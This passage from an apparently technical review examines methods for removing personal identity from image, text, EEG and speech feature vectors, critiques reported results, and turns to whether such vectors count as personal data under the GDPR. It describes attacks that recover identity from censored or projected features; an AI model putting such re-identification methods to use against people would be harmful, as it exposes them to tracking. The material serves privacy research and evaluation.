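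Suppose D and C both give the right answer a probability of 0.9. With γ = 1, the two terms cancel and the total is 0. Now suppose a change to the encoder lowers D's probability to 0.5, which is chance level for two people, and C's to 0.8. The total falls to −0.69 + 0.22 = −0.47, so training would make the change. With γ = 0.1, the same change raises the total from 0.09 to 0.15, so training would not make it.

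Training alternates between improving D while the encoder stays fixed and adjusting E and C while D stays fixed. Many systems combine these steps by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and D. This layer passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the correction that flows back to the encoder by a negative number. The same calculation then makes D better at identifying people while making the encoder's features less useful to D. In the glasses example, this pushes the encoder to shrink the number that separates Ana from Ben, which ordinary training did not do.

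### Penalising information about identity

The other approach has no adversary. It aims to maximise

I(z, y) − β I(z, x) − λ I(z, s),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards features that reveal the task label. The second penalises them for revealing anything about the photo, and the third for revealing who is in it. The weights β and λ set the size of the two penalties.

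Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large network, so Song and Shmatikov use an approximation from earlier work. The encoder outputs a range for each feature and draws the actual value at random from it. Training then maximises the average of

log p(y | z) − (β + λ) · KL[q(z | x) ‖ q(z)] + λ log p(x | z, s).

The middle term measures how far the distribution of features for one photo, q(z | x), differs from the distribution for all photos, q(z). Features that make a photo stand out therefore cost something. The last term rewards a decoder for rebuilding the photo from the features and the person's identity. Since the decoder receives the identity separately, storing it in the features as well brings no benefit and still costs something under the middle term. (Song and Shmatikov print a minus sign before the last term, which would reward bad reconstructions and is presumably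 a typo.)

### Recognising expressions without recognising people

Expression recognition is a natural test for censoring because it doesn't require knowing who is in the picture. *VGAN-Based Image Representation Learning for Privacy-Preserving Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen, Konrad and Ishwar, 2018) also supplies identity separately. Its system, PPRL-VGAN, turns a face into 128 features. A decoder combines these with a code for another person and draws that person with the original expression. Three classifiers check whether the result looks real, shows the requested person and has the right expression. The features have to contain the expression but not the identity, which the code provides.

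In *An Adversarial Learning Framework for Preserving Users' Anonymity in Face-Based Emotion Recognition*, Narula, Wang and Chaspari (2020) freeze the identity classifier and train the convolutional layers to make it fail. They then freeze those layers and retrain the classifier, repeating both steps for up to 50 rounds.

*Facial Expression Recognition with Controlled Privacy Preservation and Feature Compensation* (Xu, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, 2024) hides identity in the video itself rather than in features. A wavelet transform splits each video into coarse and fine detail. A separate network alters each part until a frozen identity classifier fails on it, and a third network restores some of the expression information lost in the process.

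Ning, Salah and Onal Ertugrul (2024) got the best result for the task itself in *Representation Learning and Identity Adversarial Training for Facial Behavior Understanding*. They trained a transformer to detect action units, which are movements of single facial muscles, and used a gradient reversal layer to hide identity.

| | Task score, before → after | Identity accuracy, before → after | Guessing identity |
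|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 6 cartoon characters | 100% → 100% | 100% → 22.4% | 16.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, 8 people | 87.9% → 87.6% | 100% → 20.6% | 12.5% |
| Narula and colleagues, 10 people | 84.3% → 81.6% | 90.4% → 25.8% | 10% |
| Narula and colleagues, 15 people | 44.6% → 49.1% | 78.4% → 1.0% | 6.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, 91 people | 87.2% → 78.8% | 100% → 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Ning and colleagues, 41 people | 66.6 → 67.1 (F1) | 83% → 27.9% | 2.4% |

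(F1 combines missed and false detections into one score. The "before" figures for Chen and Xu and their colleagues come from unprotected images and videos.)

Several of these results are weaker than they look. Chen and colleagues also trained a probe on the redrawn faces, and it identified the original cartoon character 28.3% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the probe on the features. The redrawn faces can't contain more information about the original identity than the features they came from, so the probe on the features must have missed some of that information, perhaps because it had only a sixth as many training examples.

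Narula and colleagues' 1.0% is well below chance. They had only 60 original photos of the 15 people, about four each, and made the rest by rotating, flipping and adding noise. When a test holds back one of a person's four photos, the classifier has less training data for that person than for most of the others, so it will tend to name somebody else if the features carry no identity information. The 1.0% may well mean that the probe found nothing, but the test is too small to establish that. The apparent gain in emotion accuracy corresponds to about three of the original photos.

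In Xu and colleagues' test, accuracy fell much more for some emotions than the average suggests. Recognition of sadness fell from 80.8% to 40.9%, while recognition of happiness fell by less than two points. The identity result has a more serious weakness, because they measured the leak with a classifier that had the same weights as the frozen classifiers the system had learned to defeat.

Xu and colleagues' comparison with blurring shows that testing with a frozen classifier can be misleading. The classifier identified only 2.15% of the actors after heavy blurring, but 72.45% once they trained a network to undo the blur. Their own method protected identity much better, with the classifier's accuracy rising only from 2.0% to 5.65% after recovery. However, they trained the recovery network only to match pixels, and the main experiments don't include a new identity classifier trained directly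 on the protected videos.

### Gender without identity on FaceScrub

Song and Shmatikov censored the last layer of their FaceScrub gender classifier with each method, then trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary.

They also devised a stronger attack for censored features. The attacker first trains a separate network to recognise people from the auxiliary photos. A small network T then learns to convert each photo's censored features z into z_aux, the features the attacker's network produces for that photo, by minimising ‖T(z) − z_aux‖². At the same time, a probe learns to name the person from T(z).

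| Features | Gender | Identity, ordinary new probe | Identity, conversion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored | 98.77% | 33.65% | – |
| Adversarial training | 97.90% | 30.23% | 40.37% |
| Information-theoretic method | 97.66% | 10.61% | 16.40% |
| Guessing | 53.53% | 1.42% | 1.42% |

Adversarial training barely reduced the leak, and increasing γ hardly helped and lowered gender accuracy. The information-theoretic method reduced the probe's success by about two-thirds and lowered gender accuracy by 1.1 points.

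T can't add information about the person in a leaked vector, since it receives only that vector. It probably helps because the attacker's own network provides a more detailed target than a name does. The 40.37% is higher than the 33.65% for uncensored features, but this doesn't mean that censoring increased the leak, because Song and Shmatikov report no conversion attack on uncensored features, where it might have done even better. They also give the gain over the ordinary probe as 12.24 points, but 40.37% minus 30.23% is 10.14 points, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

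The success of the information-theoretic method may have little to do with its identity term. Song and Shmatikov set β, the weight on compression, to 0.01 and λ, the weight on the identity term, to 0.0001. Raising β reduced the leak further, while raising λ on FaceScrub left it unchanged and eventually stopped the network from learning gender. General compression, which discards details of all kinds, therefore probably accounted for most of the reduction. A run with λ = 0 would have tested this.

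### Why a new attacker beats the old one

An adversary can score no better than chance during training while the features still contain the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured this gap in a network trained to classify the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, which they approximated from dialect. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary scored 49.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it scored 56.0%. An attacker had reached 64.5% when the encoder was trained without an adversary, so adversarial training had removed only a little over half of the attacker's advantage over guessing.

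Part of the explanation is that the encoder changes at every training step, so the adversary's score reflects how well it has adapted to those changes. A new attacker, by contrast, can be trained for as long as necessary on a fixed encoder.

*Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training* (Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti, 2018) describes why a retrained classifier can still recover an attribute that the encoder was trained to hide. An image often contains several clues to the same attribute, and training hides the ones that the current adversary relies on, so a retrained classifier can use the others. For instance, if the adversary recognises Ana by her jaw, the encoder may suppress the jaw and keep the spacing of her eyes.

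The encoder can also defeat an adversary by making it confidently wrong. Suppose the adversary has learned that a positive z₂ means Ana. If the encoder reverses the sign of z₂, the adversary names the wrong person every time, which the training objective rewards. But a new probe trained on the new features learns that a negative z₂ means Ana and is always right.

Pittaluga and colleagues' remedy applies to attributes with two values. They train the encoder to reverse the adversary's current prediction, whether right or wrong, which pushes the adversary towards uncertainty instead of confident mistakes. They tested this by hiding one type of scene, such as an army base, then froze the encoder and trained new classifiers on its output until the classifiers stopped improving. These classifiers recovered much less than classifiers trained on an encoder from standard adversarial training.

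Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by making it larger, giving it more weight in training, and using several adversaries at once. Each change reduced the leak, but none removed it entirely, and weights above 5 prevented the network from learning its main task.

In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) attack altered photos using much the same idea as Song and Shmatikov's conversion. They start with two copies of a face-recognition model. One processes an ordinary photo, and the other learns to produce the same vector from the altered version. They tested the attack on four tools that alter a photo so that friends still recognise the person but face recognition fails. After training on 2,048 images of 1,024 people, the attack had a rank-1 accuracy of 48.4% to 89.6% when only the query or only the gallery was altered.

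These tools have to leave a face recognisable to humans, so they must keep some identity information. Censored expression features don't have to, so they might resist the attack better. But Guo and colleagues also broke DecoyFace, the defence for split face recognition, which had withstood a network trained to rebuild the original face. Evidently, withstanding one trained attack doesn't reliably predict whether a defence will withstand another.

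### Censoring one layer and attacking another

Someone who has the network itself can choose which layer to use. Song and Shmatikov therefore censored each layer of the gender classifier in turn and repeated their repurposing test from every layer. The last column below gives the attacker's advantage over training from scratch, in percentage points, from whichever layer worked best:

| Censored layer | Change in gender accuracy, γ = 0.5 | Change in gender accuracy, γ = 1 | Attacker's best advantage, γ = 0.5 |
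|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | −1.66 | −45.25 | 0.46 |
| Convolutional 2 | −2.87 | −20.30 | 0.95 |
| Convolutional 3 | −0.64 | −45.20 | 1.49 |
| Fully connected 1 | −0.16 | −0.52 | 6.73 |
| Fully connected 2 | +0.05 | −0.86 | 7.42 |

Censoring the last layer, as most earlier work did, barely reduced gender accuracy but left the convolutional layers as useful to an attacker as before. The training objective doesn't constrain those layers directly, because the adversary receives only the last layer's output. Strong censoring of the first or third convolutional layer lowered gender accuracy by 45 points to 53.5%, the same as always guessing the more common gender.

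The results at γ = 0.5 are more encouraging than the dilemma Song and Shmatikov describe. Censoring the third convolutional layer lowered gender accuracy by 0.64 points and left the attacker an advantage of at most 1.49 points over training from scratch. Later layers compute their output from the censored one, so they can't recover what it discards, and here the earlier layers gave the attacker little advantage either. But the gains from repurposing the original classifier fluctuated by several points, so a difference this small could be noise. Even if the attacker gains no advantage, a probe might still find identity in the features.

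A company that releases only last-layer features doesn't expose the earlier layers, so the 30.23% and 40.37% on last-layer features matter more to it than this table.

### When the task and identity are correlated

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the task label itself says something about the person. Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, prove a lower limit for a task with two labels and an attribute with two values, 0 and 1:

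Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½ (d − √ADV)².

Err₀ and Err₁ are the task's error rates in the two groups. ADV, the attacker's advantage, is the share of group 1 that the best possible attacker assigns to group 1, minus the share of group 0 that it assigns to group 1. It is 0 if no attacker can do better than guessing and 1 if a perfect attack is possible. The distance d (the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence) compares how often each label occurs in the two groups. It is 0 if the labels are equally common in both and 1 if the groups share no labels. The limit holds as long as ADV is no larger than d².

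Suppose the task is to detect smiles. Ana smiles in 90% of her photos and Ben smiles in 10% of his, so d² is 0.53. If the features reveal nothing about which of them is in the photo, ADV is 0 and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.27.

The actual error in this example is higher. With such features, a classifier has to predict smiles equally often for Ana and Ben. If it predicts a smile in half of each person's photos, it is wrong about at least 40% of Ana's and 40% of Ben's, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.8. Any other shared rate between 10% and 90% gives the same minimum total. If Ana and Ben smiled equally often, d would be 0 and the theorem would not imply any errors.

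Expression recognition is a more promising place to hide identity than gender classification because its labels needn't reveal anything about the person. A drop in accuracy like the 8 points in Xu and colleagues' work probably reflects the method more than a fundamental limit. A working gender classifier can't conceal identity perfectly, but the unavoidable leak can be small when there are many people. On FaceScrub, an attacker who knows only a person's gender is limited to 2.84% accuracy in identifying them, far below the leaks that remained after censoring.

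Ning and colleagues found that censoring can even improve action-unit detection. Their datasets contain hundreds of frames of each person and at most 140 people, so a network can learn which muscle movements tend to go with a certain face, a shortcut that fails on new people. When they tested on people outside the training folds, censoring raised the F1 score on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' limit, which concerns accuracy on the same population in which the correlation holds.

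### Is the leak intrinsic?

Song and Shmatikov's claim that the leak may be intrinsic to some tasks rests largely on these failures of censoring. The expression studies seem to contradict it, but none of those studies gave its protection as hard a test:

| | New probe after training | Probe stronger than the training adversary | Identity test on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No adversary attacked the features | No |
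| Narula and colleagues | Yes | No, same design | No |
| Xu and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Ning and colleagues | Yes | No, both linear | Apparently not |
| Song and Shmatikov | Yes | Yes, the conversion attack | No |

Ning and colleagues chose a weak adversary, a linear classifier. It makes more mistakes than a deeper one, which gives the encoder a stronger training signal, and they found that this worked better for detecting action units. The choice is sensible for accuracy on new faces. Pittaluga and colleagues point out that simple adversaries are enough for generalisation, but that privacy has to hold against a determined attacker. The 27.9% rate is already more than ten times the rate for guessing, and a nonlinear probe might well achieve a higher one.

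With censoring, a closed-set test, which includes no new people, can exaggerate the protection, whereas in the earlier experiments it could exaggerate the leak. An encoder trained to make eight people look alike may do nothing to hide the identity of a ninth. A proper test would censor the encoder on one group, freeze it, and train a strong probe on the features of another group. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the attacker's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7% on tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

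The argument that the leak is intrinsic isn't strong either. An encoder that outputs only the gender label avoids the leak, so the task can't require it. Song and Shmatikov also came close to hiding the specific type of scene in a network trained to tell indoor from outdoor scenes. The information-theoretic method cut a probe's accuracy on scene type from 31.03% to 2.29%, compared with 1.37% for guessing, and the conversion attack raised it only to 3.10%. Accuracy on the main task fell by 1.6 points. Their FaceScrub experiment shows only that two particular methods failed to hide identity in one small network.

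Features meant for reuse are harder to protect. Stadler and colleagues censored networks trained on facial attributes such as "smiling", each time hiding the attribute that leaked most. That attribute became harder to infer, but in every case the features still gave an attacker a larger gain over guessing on some other attribute than they gave on the intended task. Similarly, features censored to hide identity could keep a probe from naming a person and still reveal the person's sex, ethnicity and age.

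Every method here also requires training photos labelled by identity. Narula and colleagues found few image collections with labels for both identity and emotion, which is partly why their tests were so small. A company that wants to hide identity would first have to build a labelled collection of faces, which is itself sensitive.

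## Removing identity by a linear projection

Censoring requires retraining the encoder, and a company that uses a public encoder may lack the data or the desire to do that. George and colleagues propose an identity sanitization projection (ISP), which leaves the encoder unchanged and deletes certain directions from each vector it produces. They fit the projection once, on photos of people with known identities, and applying it to a new vector takes a single matrix multiplication.

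### Working the projection out by hand

ISP starts by averaging each person's vectors, which largely cancels out pose, lighting and background and leaves what the person's photos have in common. If μᵢ is the average for person i and μ is the average over all people, the differences μᵢ − μ form the columns of a matrix M. A singular value decomposition of M finds perpendicular directions in which people's averages differ, ordered by the size of the differences. The top r directions form the columns of a matrix U, and the projection is

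P = I − UUᵀ,

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying a vector by P removes its components along those r directions.

Suppose an encoder outputs three numbers, and three people have these averages:

| | Average | Minus overall average | After ISP, r = 1 | After ISP, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (6, 2, 4) | (2, −2, 1) | (4, 4, 4) | (4, 4, 0) |
| Ben | (2, 6, 4) | (−2, 2, 1) | (4, 4, 4) | (4, 4, 0) |
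| Cleo | (4, 4, 1) | (0, 0, −2) | (4, 4, 1) | (4, 4, 0) |

The overall average is (4, 4, 3). Ana and Ben differ only in the balance between the first two numbers, which gives the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2. Along it, the three people sit at 2.83, −2.83 and 0. The square root of the sum of their squares, called the singular value, is 4. The other direction is (0, 0, 1), where they sit at 1, 1 and −2, with a singular value of about 2.45. With r = 1, ISP removes only the first direction:

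P(x, y, z) = ((x + y)/2, (x + y)/2, z).

Ana and Ben now have the same average, but Cleo still stands out. With r = 2, ISP also sets the third number to zero, and all three averages coincide. Other information survives. If a bright background raises the first two numbers by 3, a photo of Ana in front of it changes from (9, 5, 4) to (7, 7, 0), which still reveals the background. (George and colleagues also scale every vector to length 1 before and after the projection, which the example leaves out.)

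The differences from the overall average add up to zero, so three people can differ in at most two directions, and the 320 people George and colleagues used can differ in at most 319.

### What linear erasure can guarantee

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), finds the directions by training classifiers. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted attribute, delete every direction it uses, and train another on what remains, repeating this until a new classifier does no better than guessing. Each round is certain to disable the classifier just trained, but another linear classifier could still succeed if training failed to find it. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still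 scored 85.0%.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant answer, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average feature vector. Here, each class is a person. A linear classifier's average output for a person equals its output for that person's average vector. With a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, variation around that average cannot lower the expected loss. So if everyone has the same average vector, the classifier does at least as well by giving the output for that vector every time.

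Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by the mean squared change:

x′ = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, Q picks out the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions to remove 18 parts of speech from a language model's features. INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing. INLP would be even less practical for identity, because a classifier for 320 people has 320 rows of weights, so one round could delete 320 of CLIP's 512 dimensions.

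ISP is one of the methods based on averages. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had already found that a single projection of this kind hides gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. ISP is even closer to Spectral Attribute Removal, which George and colleagues cite and which takes its directions from the covariance between features and labels. When everyone has the same number of photos, as here, that covariance matrix is M times a constant, so the two methods use the same directions.

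Belrose and colleagues' theorem gives the full linear guarantee for a projection that deletes every difference between the averages. The version of ISP that George and colleagues tested doesn't meet this condition, because it removed 192 directions for CLIP, DINOv3 and SSCD and 256 for DINOv2, while the differences between 320 people's averages can span 319. Up to 127 directions of difference therefore remain in CLIP's vectors, even for the people used to fit the projection. Scaling the projected vectors back to length 1 can also make the averages differ again, because it stretches some vectors more than others.

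Guaranteeing that many people have the same average features would remove most of the feature space. Removing all 319 directions would leave 193 of CLIP's 512 dimensions and 65 of DINOv3's 384. With 513 or more people, the averages could span CLIP's entire space, and the only projection sure to equalise them would remove every dimension.

### Results on people outside the fitting set

George and colleagues fitted ISP on 320 people and tested it on 80 others, again with a linear probe and a target FMR of 0.01%. They also applied projections fitted on one photo collection to the other. These are some of the TMRs:

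| Test collection and encoder | Probe's training photos per person | No projection | ISP from same collection | ISP from other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-20, DINOv3 | 1 | 4.5% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| CelebA-20, CLIP | 1 | 16.4% | 11.9% | 10.9% |
| CelebA-20, CLIP | 16 | 19.8% | 13.0% | 10.2% |
| VGGFace2-20, DINOv3 | 1 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VGGFace2-20, CLIP | 1 | 3.5% | 0.1% | 13.0% |
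| VGGFace2-20, CLIP | 16 | 14.1% | 2.3% | 4.6% |

George and colleagues conclude that ISP drives linear access to identity "to near-chance". But at an FMR of 0.01%, a probe with no information about identity would accept only 0.01% of same-person pairs. After ISP, the probe still accepts 2.1% with DINOv3 features, about 200 times the chance rate, and 11.9% with CLIP features, more than 1,000 times. CLIP's rate is also above the 5% maximum TMR that they give as an example of a privacy target for choosing r.

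The hardest result to explain is the rise from 3.5% to 13.0% when the CelebA-20 projection was applied to CLIP's vectors for VGGFace2-20. Deleting directions can't add information about identity, but it can remove irrelevant variation that had misled a poorly fitted probe. A new threshold was also chosen for each combination, which may have contributed to the rise. The 3.5% may be too low, since the same encoder scored 10.0% and 14.1% when the probe had more training photos. The test has too few different-person pairs to measure such a strict FMR well, so both the 3.5% and the 13.0% could be far off.

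George and colleagues' additional analyses also give inconsistent results. In the main results, CLIP has a TMR of 13.0% on CelebA-20 after ISP with 16 photos per person. In a separate test of different values of r, its TMR is 3.5% in what should be the same setting. When ISP was fitted on more people, DINOv3's TMR was 1.5% with 320 people, 5.4% with 640 and 3.9% with 2,000, while CLIP's was 3.5%, 6.7% and 1.5%, although George and colleagues report that protection "does not degrade".

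ISP probably reduces the leak, since the leak is smaller with ISP in nearly all the comparisons within one collection. It is unclear how much ISP reduces the leak in CLIP, the encoder where a reduction is most needed.

### The cost to other uses

To measure what the projection costs, George and colleagues fitted it on VGGFace2-20 faces and then classified ImageNet photos. One test gave each photo the label of its nearest neighbours and the other used a linear probe. The results are percentages of the accuracy without any projection:

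| | ISP, neighbours | ISP, linear probe | LEACE, neighbours | LEACE, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.3% | 100.7% | 98.5% | 105.6% |
| DINOv2 | 100.1% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| DINOv3 | 97.3% | 93.5% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| SSCD | 85.4% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 82.6% |

SSCD was built to find copied pictures, so its performance at that task matters more than its losses here on classifying objects. On DISC2021, a standard copy-detection test, it ranked the right picture first 95.0% as often as it did before the projection. The service would lose about one in twenty of the copies it used to find with its top result.

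CLIP's 105.6% shows that the linear-probe figures are imprecise. Deleting directions doesn't let a linear classifier do anything it couldn't do before, so the gain probably comes from how the researchers fitted the classifier. They also don't report how much identity LEACE left in the vectors, so readers can't tell from the table which method makes the better trade-off.

ImageNet is an easy test for a projection fitted on faces, because it mostly tests whether an encoder can tell different kinds of object apart. One use George and colleagues intend is finding reused portraits, which depends partly on differences between faces. They didn't test whether the projected vectors can still be used to find one portrait among thousands.

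### Is identity confined to a compact subspace?

George and colleagues conclude that identity "concentrates in a compact, transferable linear subspace". If so, an operator could fit one projection and use it everywhere. But removing 192 directions took out 37.5% of CLIP's dimensions and half of DINOv3's, and some of the leak remained. In the test that varied r, deleting 64 directions lowered CLIP's TMR on CelebA-20 only from 7.3% to 6.6%. The claim fits DINOv3 better, since the same deletion lowered its TMR from 6.2% to 2.3%.

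The evidence for transfer rests partly on principal angles, which measure how closely two subspaces align. The calculation finds the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. A cosine of 1 means the subspaces share a direction. George and colleagues report a largest cosine of 0.9998 for CLIP and 1.0000 for DINOv3 between the subspaces fitted on CelebA-20 and VGGFace2-20, and call this "near-perfect alignment".

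The largest cosine describes only the best-matching pair out of 192. It would also be high for subspaces with nothing in common but their size. If two large random subspaces each take up a fraction f of the space, with f at most one half, their largest cosine is close to

2√(f(1 − f)).

The formula gives 0.97 for CLIP, where f is 0.375, and 1.00 for DINOv3, where f is 0.5. George and colleagues measured the same value for DINOv3. CLIP's figure is slightly above the random one, but a single shared direction, such as the difference between men and women, would be enough to explain it. The average cosine over all 192 pairs would be more informative.

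The number of deleted directions is also a poor measure of how many dimensions identity occupies. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves this for methods like INLP. In a simplified version of its example, a number s determines the label and n is unrelated noise. If the encoder outputs (s, n), deleting one direction removes the label information. If it outputs the same information as (s + n, n), a classifier can recover s by subtracting. Deleting the direction it uses leaves the sum of the two outputs, s + 2n, which still depends on s, so the method has to delete a second direction. ISP has a related weakness, because multiplying one of an encoder's outputs by ten would change which directions rank highest, and therefore the r needed to reach a privacy target.

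A subspace that identifies people can be small and still overlap with directions used for other tasks. Metz and colleagues fine-tuned a large transformer to recognise faces, bodies and objects together. About 100 directions computed from object photos were nearly enough for it to recognise faces. That network was trained on all these tasks at once, so a frozen CLIP may be organised differently. Still, deleting the directions that identify people could in principle remove much other useful information.

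### Ways around the guarantee

George and colleagues describe ISP as a certificate that any linear probe trained on other people will operate near chance. They argue that a linear score can't separate two people whose averages coincide. This holds at best for the people whose averages went into M. Suppose a fourth person, Dan, has the average (7, 7, 3) in the three-number example. With r = 2, ISP turns his average into (7, 7, 0), while the averages of Ana, Ben and Cleo all become (4, 4, 0). ISP kept the direction that identifies Dan because the other three didn't differ in it. Only measurements can settle whether strangers differ mostly in the same directions as the 320 people, and the measurements for CLIP are not reassuring.

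People can also differ in ways that averages don't capture. Suppose the one number that survives the projection is always 4 in Ben's photos, but 2 in half of Ana's and 6 in the other half, perhaps because hers come from two events. Both averages are 4, so the theorem applies, and a linear classifier can do no better under cross-entropy than give every photo the same probabilities. But the rule "Ben if the number is near 4, otherwise Ana" is always right. Even the linear cutoff "Ana if above 5" is right for 75% of photos if each person has equally many, because the theorem covers only convex losses and accuracy isn't one. This problem especially affects verification at a strict threshold, which depends on the most similar pairs, because two photos of Ana from the same event would still match closely.

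Equal averages can hide differences within groups too. Suppose instead that Ana's number is 6 when she smiles and 2 when she doesn't, while Ben's is 2 when he smiles and 6 when he doesn't. If both smile in half their photos, both average 4, but an attacker who can tell from the record whether the person is smiling can tell them apart. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found leaks of this kind after applying LEACE to 85 pairs of two-valued CelebA attributes. The erased attribute remained detectable among photos with the same task label in all four encoders they tested. They also note that LEACE's guarantee holds for the data used to fit it but doesn't automatically extend to new data.

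George and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers on the projected vectors to test whether a non-linear attacker could recover identity. For CLIP on CelebA-20 with 16 photos per person, the network's TMR fell from 26.9% before ISP to 0.5% after. On VGGFace2-20, its TMR after ISP was 0% for all four encoders. They rightly say that this does not guarantee protection against non-linear attacks.

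The neural network's 0.5% is weak evidence even as a test, because the linear probe still reached 13.0% after ISP in the same CelebA-20 setting. A neural network of this kind can closely imitate a linear probe, so a well-trained one should have done about as well. The 0.5% probably reflects the network's training more than what the vectors contain. ISP also made little difference to the attacks that rebuild faces from vectors, but those had rarely succeeded before ISP, so there was little room for improvement.

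Methods that aim to stop non-linear attackers face a similar trade-off between protection and usefulness. *LEOPARD*, the projection described in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), makes an attribute harder to recover when it keeps fewer dimensions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every non-linear attacker without damaging the features requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

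### Erasing identity from brain recordings and voices

Most research on linear erasure concerns attributes with only a few values, such as gender. Recent studies of brain recordings and speech address problems closer to erasing identity.

*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) applied LEACE to three transformer encoders of EEG, the electrical activity measured on the scalp, using four datasets of 17 to 65 people. Linear probes identified people with 59% to 99.5% accuracy before erasure, and at or below chance in every case afterwards. A small neural network also did poorly on most of the erased features, but with an encoder called REVE it still identified 56.4% of recordings from 36 people, compared with 2.8% for guessing. The linear probe scored 1.1% on those same features, so passing a linear test does not rule out a large leak.

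Several of the linear scores were 0.0%, which is suspiciously low. This is probably because Lin and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same recordings they later used to test the probe. If every person has the same average across all recordings, a person whose training recordings average slightly above it must have test recordings that average slightly below it, so the probe is systematically wrong. The near-zero scores therefore don't show how well LEACE would work on new recordings, let alone new people.

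Erasing identity sometimes improved task performance. Accuracy at detecting mental arithmetic rose by 6 to 12 points, presumably because differences between people had obscured the signal. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) reports a small gain in emotion recognition after removing 12 directions from the EEG features of 15 people. The removal also made four kinds of probe worse at identifying people, with the linear probe affected most.

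Linear erasure can fail when each class has few examples, because the class averages are then unreliable. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove the source of news articles from document vectors. Retrieval did not improve for a collection with dozens of sources, many with only a handful of articles. Photo collections also often contain many people and few pictures of each.

Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025) tested erasure on new people in *Eta-WavLM*. They ran recordings through WavLM, a general speech encoder, and through a separate model trained to recognise speakers. They then learned a linear map that predicts WavLM's features from the speaker model's vector, and subtracted the prediction from the features. On ten speakers from a separate test set, a newly trained classifier's accuracy at identifying them fell from 82.3% to 55.7%. Random guessing would be right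 about 10% of the time if each speaker had equally many recordings, so most of the leak remained.

This approach works for speakers it has not seen before because it measures each new voice instead of relying on the averages of known speakers. For photos, the equivalent would be running a face-recognition model on every picture, which the companies using ISP want to avoid.

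## Whether a feature vector is personal data in law

Companies that avoid face recognition for legal reasons, like those George and colleagues describe, may assume that general-purpose image features are safer to keep. Suppose an online print shop in the EU uses CLIP to convert every customer photo into a vector, then stores the vector and deletes the photo. It uses the vectors to suggest frames and albums. One photo is a portrait of a customer called Ana.

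### Could someone pick Ana out?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies only to personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

Ana's vector clearly relates to her. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, counts a picture of a person as information about that person. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) add that information can relate to someone even if revealing the link takes further processing.

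Whether Ana is identifiable depends partly on what the shop stores with the vector. If the vector is in her account record, the shop has already identified her, even if it deletes the photo. If the shop removes the account numbers, the test in Recital 26 of the GDPR becomes important. It covers all the means that the shop or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify her, given the cost, time and available technology.

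A person can be identified without being named. The EDPB considers it enough to distinguish them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. One of its examples is an advertising company that recognises visitors across websites by the configuration of their devices. The shop would be doing something similar with faces if it used its vectors to refuse orders from people who resembled an earlier fraudster.

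The obvious way to find Ana is to run a photo of her through the same public encoder and look for the nearest vector. With a different photo from the one she uploaded, this works reasonably well on a short list of candidates, but a search through a million strangers would return mostly false matches. The EDPB gives the example of someone who estimates the salaries of a whole workforce and is confident that one estimate is right, but can't tell which. It doesn't count this as an effective attack, and a search that returns mostly false matches seems similar. However, an attack that reliably identifies even one person means the dataset as a whole isn't anonymous, because everyone in it must be protected.

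The search is much easier if Ana has posted the same portrait on social media, because it only has to find a copy of the picture. Removing identity with a linear projection probably wouldn't prevent this, since George and colleagues could still find most copied pictures using their projected vectors. Deleting the shop's copy of the photo therefore gives Ana little protection if another copy is online.

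The shop can't rely on having no wish to identify anyone. The EDPB cautions against using lack of motivation as a factor, because motives are hard to prove and can change. A legal ban on identification counts, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that someone will break it. The EDPB accepts a contractual ban only as a supplement to technical measures.

### The same vectors in different hands

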